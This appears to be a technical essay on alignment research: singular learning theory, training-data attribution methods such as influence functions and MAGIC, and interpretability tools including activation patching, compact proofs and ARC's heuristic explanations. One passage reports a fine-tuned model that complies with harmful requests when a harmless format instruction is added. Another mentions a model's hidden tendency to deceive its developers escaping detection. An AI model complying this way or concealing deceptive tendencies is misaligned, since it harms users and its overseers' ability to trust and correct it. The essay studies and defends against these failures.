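*Alignment* is the problem of making sure an AI system tries to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that solving it requires understanding how training data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines the way the model generalises.

Most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, for example by adding answers to imitate or people's preferences between answers. The data affect behaviour only through the internal structure that forms in training. Two models can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently on new inputs. Ordinary tests therefore cannot rule out a dangerous difference.

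Better data may not be enough either, even if they specify the desired behaviour perfectly, so that no other behaviour has as low a loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule that ignores some of them could, like rule A, have a slightly higher loss but a much smaller $\lambda$.

Much of this research comes from Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Daniel Murfet's Timaeus project, "Singular Learning Theory for Safe AI Agents", as one of 15 small projects in its *Mathematics for Safe AI* area, with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute have since formed an organisation called Resolution.

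Trial and error may be enough without a theory, as it has been for most of machine learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers also built steam engines without a theory, but needed thermodynamics to keep them safe at extreme pressures and temperatures. The comparison makes it plausible that some theory will be necessary, but doesn't show that it will be this one. Engineers who suspect a particular shortcut can also test for it directly, for example by showing a model birds against the wrong background. Theory would help most where nobody has thought of the alternative rule, but the free-energy formula cannot list such rules.

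Another objection is that large networks may be too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, but concede that it may not be possible to understand them well enough for safety.

The most direct objection to applying the theory to neural networks is that engineers train them by gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights and may not end where the posterior is largest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the transformer experiment as evidence that the same trade-off occurs in practice. Levine adds that other researchers have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. These replies make the theory a reasonable source of hypotheses, but a prediction about a particular network still has to be tested separately.

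An agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to move right instead of going to the coin, so it failed when the coin was elsewhere. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and asks how likely a network is to learn the wrong rule when a given share of training games put the coin elsewhere. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that the answer depends on how the game is encoded as numbers. The question is still open for ordinary networks, even one with only two neurons in its hidden layer.

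## Tracing an error to training examples

Suppose a trained model misses the pedestrian in a photograph, and an engineer wants to know which training photographs are responsible. In *training data attribution*, we measure this by how much the model's loss on the failed photograph would change if we removed one training example and trained the model again. If the loss would fall, the example contributed to the error.

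Directly measuring how each training example affects an error takes one retraining per example, or 50,000 retrainings for a network trained on CIFAR-10. For a large language model, even one retraining may take too much compute. Most research on attribution is therefore about predicting the result of retraining without doing it.

### The influence function

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\ell(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$. Training finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss on $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

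$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

where $H$, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. By the chain rule, the loss on the failed input $z'$ then changes by about

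$$\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(z',\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

This is the *influence function* estimate. A negative value means that removing $z$ should reduce the loss on $z'$.

In the simplest model, an average, training on ten numbers with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ returns their mean. Suppose the mean is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. The gradient for 14 is $5-14=-9$ and $H=1$, so the estimated change in $\theta$ from removing 14 is $-9/10=-0.9$. The other nine numbers add up to 36, so their mean is 4 and the actual change is $-1$. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all ten examples when only nine remain.

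Whether the 14 does harm depends on the input. If the required answer is 3, removing the 14 cuts the loss from 2 to 0.5, but if the required answer is 7, removing it raises the loss from 2 to 4.5. The formula predicts changes of −1.8 and +1.8, which have the right signs but differ somewhat in size from the true changes of −1.5 and +2.5.

### Approximations and the retraining test

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the influence function from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues recount in *Under the Influence* (2026). Computing it requires inverting the Hessian $H$, but for a network with ten million weights, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries, which makes this infeasible.

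Researchers have found several ways round this. The crudest replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and compares gradients directly. EK-FAC approximates $H$ layer by layer from much smaller matrices. TRAK, from 2023, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages the results over several trained models. *Datamodels*, from 2022, use no derivatives. They are linear formulas that predict a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on, and they are fitted using thousands of models trained on random subsets of the data. This approach is accurate in principle, but it requires the retraining that the other methods try to avoid.

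Researchers usually test all these methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. They draw random subsets of the training set, for example a few hundred subsets that each leave out 1% of the examples. For each subset, the method predicts the loss on the chosen input by adding up its scores for the missing examples. The researchers then retrain the model on the subset and measure the real loss. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real losses, so 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

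### Differentiating through the whole of training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports a comparison in which the existing approximations did badly. They scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights.

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, also called MAGIC, does not assume that training has found a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one long formula that turns data weights into a final loss. Let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$, normally 1, and $f(w)$ the loss on the failed input after training with those weights. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

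$$-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

To compute the derivatives, the program works backwards through training from the finished model. At each step, it calculates how the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the final loss, and it adds up these contributions. This requires every intermediate state of the model, which is too much to store, so the program saves some states and recomputes the others. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made this practical for models with up to two billion parameters.

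MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Its predictions were about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions become less accurate as more data are removed, because the formula approximates a curved function with a straight line.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the language-model result in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets, and compared four methods on 50 test passages.

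| Method | What it differentiates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model only | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model only, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is slow when there are many errors to explain, because each failed input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. Explaining 1,000 errors one at a time would take as long as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while TRAK and EK-FAC take hardly any longer for many inputs than for one.

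Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce this computation by running each backward pass on a mixture of inputs and then reconstructing the result for each input. With 500 inputs and 500 passes, the scores were 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories. With 50 passes, they fell to 0.34 and 0.39. These lower scores were still better than those of alternatives using the same amount of computation, but most of MAGIC's advantage was gone.

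An engineer who has already found a failing group, such as 200 foggy photographs, can avoid much of this by attributing the group's total loss to training examples in a single pass. This is possible because MAGIC accepts any differentiable measurement of the trained model. The result identifies the examples responsible for the group's error as a whole, not for the error on each photograph.

*Bayesian influence functions* also avoid inverting $H$. They use the same kind of covariance as the susceptibilities described earlier, computed from noisy samples around the trained model. In the example of the ten numbers, suppose the samples of $\theta$ have mean 5 and variance 1/10, as the Bayesian posterior does. The covariance between $\theta$ and the loss on the number 14 is −0.9, so removing the 14 should lower $\theta$ by 0.9, the same answer as before. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free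 Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the method matches the best classical influence functions and scales better to larger models. Matching the classical functions is a modest standard, given their scores in the retraining tests above.

### What the rankings find in language models

For language models, researchers often check whether the top-ranked documents contain the fact the model stated, which is easier than retraining. Plain keyword search has beaten attribution in several of these comparisons. But a document that states the fact may not be the reason the model learned it, and documents that don't state it can also help.

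Sindlinger and colleagues therefore combined both checks. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model with the training sentences that contained it and another with all of those sentences removed, to verify that the sentences had taught it. Then they tested whether attribution would find those sentences. They used GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and how often they did varied with the method and the task.

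Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that rankings can be poor when many documents teach the same fact. They taught invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function, to a model with four billion weights, so that they knew which documents were the source. TRAK found the source about 90% of the time when one document taught each fact, but it found fewer than 10% of the sources when 50 differently worded documents did.

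Much of the trouble came from the loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, then

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{log-odds}}$$

When a model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient. (The same factor produces gradient starvation.) The words from which the model learned a fact are often ones it now predicts confidently, so they contribute almost nothing to the score, and averaging over the document dilutes their contribution further. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of those documents that simple gradient comparison found from 1% to 100%.

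They also tested the change by retraining on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 8% before the change and by 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the reduction from 30% to 46%. So part of the apparent failure of attribution came from a correctable choice in how to compute it.

### A harmful answer traced to its training data

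Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, followed a specific error in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with published training data, from discovery to retraining. In its last stage of training, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of answers. Another language model had marked one answer in each pair as better.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the model before and after this stage. The earlier version refused harmful requests. The later version also refused them when they were made alone, but it complied in 7% to 8% of its answers when the user added a harmless instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. Safety tests that use only the bare request would miss this change.

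To find the cause, they recorded the model's internal activity while it processed the harmful answer and again while it processed the refusal. They averaged the difference between the two over 150 prompts to get a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They then computed the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair in the same way, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. A separate cluster analysis had already found mislabelled pairs, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

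They then changed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the last stage of training. Deleting the pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 1.7%, a 78% drop. A gradient-based method costing $320 and a language model asked to pick out bad pairs, costing $500, both did worse on the same test than their $30 method.

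The method ranks pairs by resemblance. Unlike an influence function, it does not estimate the effect of retraining, so the causal evidence comes entirely from the retraining itself. That evidence applies to the 30,000 pairs as a set and does not show that each one was mislabelled or harmful. The error also did not disappear completely.

### Training that has not converged

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), both report that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. The derivation above may explain why, because it assumes that training reached a minimum where $H$ has an inverse. Engineers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and at that point $H$ often has no inverse, or the loss curves downwards in some directions.

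In practice people replace $H$ with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix, plus a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity, which always has an inverse. Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the result is the first-order answer to a different question. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes out the objective behind it, which for one example $z$ and a trained model $\theta_0$ is

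$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_i(\theta,\theta_0)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

$D_i$ penalises any change in the model's output on training example $i$. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new output and the old one. The estimate describes how the model would change if we pushed it away from fitting $z$ while keeping its other outputs and its weights near their current values.

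The formula's estimate can be far from the true change when training stops early. Suppose we fit the average of the ten numbers by gradient descent from 0 and stop halfway, at $\theta=2.5$. With $\lambda=0$, the formula estimates that removing the 14 changes $\theta$ by $(2.5-14)/10=-1.15$. If we repeat the half-finished training without the 14, $\theta$ stops at 2.0, halfway to the other nine numbers' average of 4, so the true change is −0.5. Differentiating through the training steps, as MAGIC does, gives −0.45.

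*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) addresses this different question, which may be reasonable for exploring which examples a model's current answers are tied to. But an engineer who wants to find which change to the data would have prevented an error needs to know how the model would behave if it were retrained on the changed data.

MAGIC's results suggest that the fragility comes from the approximations, not from using a first-order estimate. But MAGIC needs training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often get round this by treating the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

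### Missing examples and joint causes

The threshold model's error came from a missing training example, which cannot appear in a ranking of the existing ones. This seems to me the most important limit on using attribution to explain errors.

 

The influence formula can also score examples that are not in the training set, by adding weight to them instead of removing it. Adding the number 16 to the ten numbers raises their mean from 5 to 6, while the formula predicts a rise of 1.1. A team with a pool of unused photographs can therefore rank them by how much each is predicted to reduce the loss on the failed input. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC similarly to guide data collection for robots, by calculating how more or less weight on each recorded demonstration would affect performance on the target task. The formula can only score candidates that someone supplies, so it can't show that a model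 needs photographs of fog if the pool contains none.

The cause may also lie in an earlier stage of training. The MAGIC results on language models all concern fine-tuning, and an error that the base model already made cannot be traced to the fine-tuning data. J. Rosser, a doctoral student at Oxford, has a project in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* area that aims to identify whether a misbehaviour came from the base model or the fine-tuning data by comparing signals from both. The project has no published results yet.

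Examples can also cause an error jointly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model that shows a behaviour if it was trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group does not change the behaviour, so all four groups get a score of zero, but removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. Removing examples one at a time could likewise miss an error caused by fifty copies of the same wrong label.

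The standard retraining test is unlikely to expose this problem. If each test removes a random 1% of the data, about one test in 10,000 removes both members of a given pair. An engineer repairing a model would remove all the suspicious examples at once, so a high score on random removals is not enough to show that the estimates would work for that repair. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies of language models found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of real changes to the data.

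Targeted removals are the better test, and MAGIC has passed one. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on biology text, then removed the 10% of tokens MAGIC ranked as most helpful for a biosecurity test and retrained the model. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes storing compressed higher-order terms, which can capture joint effects when the removed set is small and training is stable.

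### Chance between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data can make different errors because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, so the difference can't be traced to any training example.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this matters. Let $\lambda$ now be the variance in a model's output between runs on the same data, divided by the variance due to changing the data. If researchers average $R$ runs for each subset, a method whose true correlation with the expected output is $\rho$ will appear to have a correlation of

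$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For CIFAR-10, the typical $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language tasks, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.92 and 0.85 with a single run. Some of the low scores in the literature thus reflect noise in the test. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate this noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

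In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom avoid random variation between training runs by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the runs differ only in which examples are removed. This suits an engineer who wants to know why one finished model failed. It is less useful for planning the next version, which will start from different random weights, because removing an example might fix the error in one run but not in another. Averaging MAGIC's estimates over several runs would address this, but with ten runs, explaining a single error would take as much compute as training the model 30 to 50 times.

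## Tracing an error to the model's internal computation

Retraining can show which training examples led to an error, but not how the trained network arrives at the wrong answer. Because the network computes its answer in steps, an engineer can also look for the step that causes the error.

Many explanations of single decisions skip those steps. *Feature attribution* scores each part of the input, such as each pixel, by its effect on the answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe a prominent method called *integrated gradients*. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and gives feature $i$ the score

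$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If a network mistakes a cow on a beach for a gull, these scores may show that the sand mattered most. But the formula uses only the function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways get the same scores. An engineer can't learn from the scores whether the network failed to detect the cow's shape or detected it and gave the sand more weight. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the same beach without the cow, every visible patch of sand scores zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang add that small adversarial changes to the input can alter such explanations.

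### Changing a variable inside the model

Suppose a network has an internal variable for the animal's shape, +1 for a cow and −1 for a gull, and another for the background, +1 for pasture and −1 for beach. Its last layer computes

$$\text{score}=2\cdot\text{shape}+3\cdot\text{background}$$

and the network answers "cow" if the score is positive. A cow on a beach scores $2-3=-1$, so the network answers "gull".

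An *intervention* sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Setting the background signal to 0 gives a score of 2 and the right answer, so that signal caused the error.

This doesn't yet show where the fault lies, because setting the shape to 2 would also correct the answer. To locate the fault, we need the requirement that only the animal should count. The fault is then the background's weight of 3. Any background weight of at least 0 but less than 2 would give the right answer for all four combinations of animal and background. From this explanation, we can also predict an error we haven't looked at yet. A gull on pasture scores $-2+3=1$, so the network will call it a cow.

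In real networks, researchers usually intervene by *activation patching*, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs. The first uses the original input, the second uses an altered input without the relevant signal, and the third repeats one of them with a single component's value copied from the other. Copying a value from the altered run into the original tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient.

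The result can depend on whether the replacement is zero, an average or a value from another input. Zero is a slightly odd choice in the cow example, since no picture there has a background of 0. Networks can also have backups, so switching off a component may change nothing even if the network normally relies on it.

### Testing a whole explanation

A *causal abstraction* is a simple causal model whose interventions match those on the network. It comes with a mapping from groups of neurons to its variables. The usual measure of the match is *interchange intervention accuracy*, described in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025).

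To test the cow formula, we take an image of a cow on a beach and one of a gull on pasture, and replace the cow's background value in the formula with the gull's. The formula now gives $2+3=5$, or "cow". We make the same swap in the network by copying the activations of the neurons that supposedly represent the background from the gull image to the cow image. The accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the formula and the network give the same answer.

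If the formula passes, an engineer can describe the error region using two variables, animal and background, instead of a million pixels. The region is the set of pictures in which the two don't match. But someone has to think of the formula first. Search algorithms can look for the neurons that fit a proposed model, but Méloux and colleagues note that nobody has a systematic way to choose which models to propose.

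### An error traced to two coefficients

Researchers have traced the errors of one very small network to its weights. The network has ten weights and comes from the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights. Given two random numbers, it must output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times.

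The researchers worked through the weights and found that, when the numbers are close, the network decides by the sign of

$$a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

If $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal, this would always give the right answer. In the trained network they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The network can therefore fail only when the two numbers are within about 0.05% of each other. On a plot of $x_0$ against $x_1$, these failures form two thin wedges along the diagonal, with a total probability of

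$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured error rate. The researchers then built a network of the same design with weights of exactly 1 and −1, which makes the coefficients equal, and it made no errors. This intervention on the weights, rather than on an activation, confirms that equal coefficients remove the error. Because it reset all the weights together, it doesn't identify a single faulty one.

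This is about as good as an explanation of an error can be, because it gives the error region, the cause and a repair that works. But the task is simple enough that a programmer could solve it in a single line of code.

### Blaming the encoder or the head

For larger networks, researchers can sometimes narrow an error down to one part. An image classifier usually consists of an *encoder*, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a *head*, which turns that list into an answer. If the network never detected the cow, the fault is in its encoder. If it detected the cow but gave the sand more weight, the fault may be in its head.

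In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart using CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. They studied a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as truck, ship and frog, with 96.7% accuracy. They fitted a linear map that translates the network's lists of numbers into CLIP's. For each picture the network got wrong, they passed the translated list to CLIP's classifier.

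If CLIP picks the right class given the network's list, the list contained the necessary information, so Hu and colleagues attribute the error to the head. If CLIP picks a wrong class, they attribute the error to the encoder. For one misclassified ship, CLIP picked "frog", which counts as an encoder error. For another, CLIP picked "ship" but the head had predicted "dog", which counts as a head error.

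The method works only for pictures that CLIP classifies correctly when given them directly. This was true for 145 of the network's 163 errors, of which 61 were classed as encoder errors and 84 as head errors. To check the method, the team deliberately damaged the network by randomising some of its weights.

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| All convolutional layers of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
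| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Only the third block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The result for the damaged head is encouraging. The model now got nearly every picture wrong, but the encoder was intact, and the method attributed only 2% of the errors to it, compared with 42% before the damage. The translation to CLIP therefore rarely goes wrong by itself. The result in the last row is much worse, because the method attributed 72% of the errors to the head even though the damage was in the encoder.

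Hu and colleagues also used CLIP to name concepts that the encoder handled badly. Trucks with encoder errors differed from correctly classified trucks by 25 to 45 percentage points in comparisons such as "more like wheels than like a tail". The researchers concluded that the model seems to have trouble with wheels and text, but only eight trucks had encoder errors, so each one accounted for 12.5 percentage points.

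The planted damage tests whether the method can locate a known fault, but it doesn't confirm where the method located the 145 real errors. One could check this for the head by retraining only the head and counting how many of the 84 errors attributed to it disappear. Hu and colleagues leave retraining and repair to future work.

### Compact proofs

People who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to output the largest of $K$ whole numbers, a task called *Max-of-K*. For the main experiment, they trained 151 networks with $K = 4$ and numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

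Each network has a single attention step, which sets how much attention each of the four positions gets. Gross and colleagues found that larger numbers get more attention, and that each increase of 1 in the number multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The network then copies what it attends to into its output. A 53 gets about 41 times as much attention as a 50, but in a sequence of one 53 and three 52s, the 53 gets only a little over half of the total.

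The copying is typically reliable for numbers above about 6. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible sequences contain nothing larger than 6, which is less than a fifth of the average number of errors. Most errors must therefore have another cause, and near-ties such as 53 and 52 are the obvious candidates.

A proof in this setting establishes a lower bound on the accuracy of a particular trained network. It combines a general theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy with a record of that calculation for the network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

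The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but there are $64^K$ sequences of length $K$, so the method quickly becomes impractical as $K$ grows.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on 53, 20, 20, 10 and on 53, 50, 50, 10, along with a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 53, 20, 50, 10. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which reduces the work from about $64^4$ cases to a small multiple of $64^3$.

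Gross and colleagues went further by using their account of the attention step. A full description of this step is a 64-by-64 table of the attention that each number receives for each possible last number. The last number hardly affects these values, so a single list of 64 values describes the table almost completely. The proof can use this list and assume the worst case for whatever the list leaves out.

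| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every triple of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. A bound of 70% means the proof could not show that the network is correct on the remaining 30% of sequences, although the network gets nearly all of them right.

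The bounds get looser because the worst cases for different parts of the network may never occur together, which is also why interval arithmetic gave too wide a range. If one part contributes $-y$ and another contributes $y$ plus something tiny, the trick in the table moves the $y$ from one term to the other before taking the minimums, so that it cancels. This is only possible if we know that the terms share $y$, so understanding the mechanism helps us tighten the bound.

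Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same length. The closer a network's attention table was to a single list, the higher the accuracy they could prove. This suggests using such proofs to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound on accuracy for the same length of proof.

The main obstacle is noise that nobody can explain. The attention table is a product of several matrices. Approximating the product directly leaves a small error. But if the proof approximates each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst possible way, it has to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the resulting bound is useless. This happened in a network with one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and suggest estimating the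 typical case instead of proving bounds for the worst case.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, is developing estimates of this kind. It has called them *heuristic explanations* and now prefers *mechanistic estimates*. They predict a model's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on examples.

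For a single neuron this is easy. If the input $x$ follows a standard bell curve, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399$$

Estimating the same average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, takes about 3,400 random inputs.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks. The method summarises each layer's activations by their *cumulants*. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, and the first cumulants of the last layer are the predicted average outputs.

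On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, and rare failures are the hardest to measure by testing. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for networks of fixed depth and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, sampling takes longer by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLUs.

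These networks had random, untrained weights. Trained networks are much harder, because their weights contain structure that an estimate has to account for. *AlgZoo* studies a trained network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of its neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. *AlgZoo* uses this idea to build a bigger network by hand that reaches 99%. But it leaves most of the trained network's neurons unexplained, does not derive the 95.3% figure, and says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. The network is far smaller than the random networks of Wu and colleagues, which have more than 300,000 weights.

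ARC plans to use such explanations to recognise inputs on which a model may fail. In the cow example, the network does well in training because animal and background nearly always agree. An engineer could check whether the two agree in a new picture. For a cow on a beach, the two variables have opposite signs, so the check flags the picture before anyone has labelled it. The explanation also predicts that the network's accuracy on any new collection of pictures will equal the share in which animal and background agree.

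*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, describes using good explanations of neural networks to predict when accuracy will fall after a distribution shift. The director thinks such explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. The director also estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

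One objection raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation selected for accounting for a model's training performance need not include mechanisms that don't affect that performance, such as a hidden tendency the model might have to deceive its developers. Requiring the explanation to cover everything else in the network would use up its capacity on irrelevant details. In a later comment, a researcher who had rejoined ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026, but that critics might not find them comforting.

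### Several explanations for one network

An explanation that looks complete may not be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every *circuit*, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed the right answer without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a system of logic gates.

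The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that behaved like the formulas' variables. They found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000.

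The choice of explanation can affect how a network is repaired. For example, exclusive or can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Under the first description, disabling the neuron for "both" should make the network wrong when both inputs are 1, but under the second there is no such neuron. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation to use, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single one out.

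Their practical reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This seems right for explaining errors. If two accounts predict the same further errors and the same effects of a repair, an engineer doesn't need to choose between them. If their predictions differ, an experiment can decide, but it has to go beyond the tests that both accounts have already passed.

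Makou and colleagues found that the problem may also be less serious than the number of circuits suggests. They extracted 75 circuits for the task of copying a word from earlier in a text, using five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Circuits found with common words looked different from those found with rare ones, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal values between common and rare words also showed that these values were interchangeable.

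In these models, the search seems to have found many versions of one mechanism. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that used two separate rules, but they may still have missed differences at particular word positions or inside a single component.

Incomplete explanations seem to be a bigger problem when studying errors. Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both necessary and sufficient, and that a circuit can match the model well on average but fail on particular inputs. Scoring circuits with every outgoing connection of their components, instead of only the connections the search selected, raised their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

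Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of inputs and a circuit gives the right answer on every input. The circuit agrees with the model on 99% of inputs, so it would normally count as an excellent explanation, but it reproduces none of the model's mistakes. A circuit meant to explain errors therefore needs a separate score on the inputs the model gets wrong.

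## Using an explanation to repair a model

One way to test an explanation of an error is to use it to repair the model. A good repair stops the model from making the known error and related ones, and preserves what it already got right. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, measure each of these three conditions on a separate set of inputs. *Efficacy* is the repaired model's accuracy on the inputs used for the repair. *Generalisation*, in a narrower sense than elsewhere, is the rise in accuracy on similar inputs not used for the repair. *Drawdown* is the fall in accuracy on unrelated inputs.

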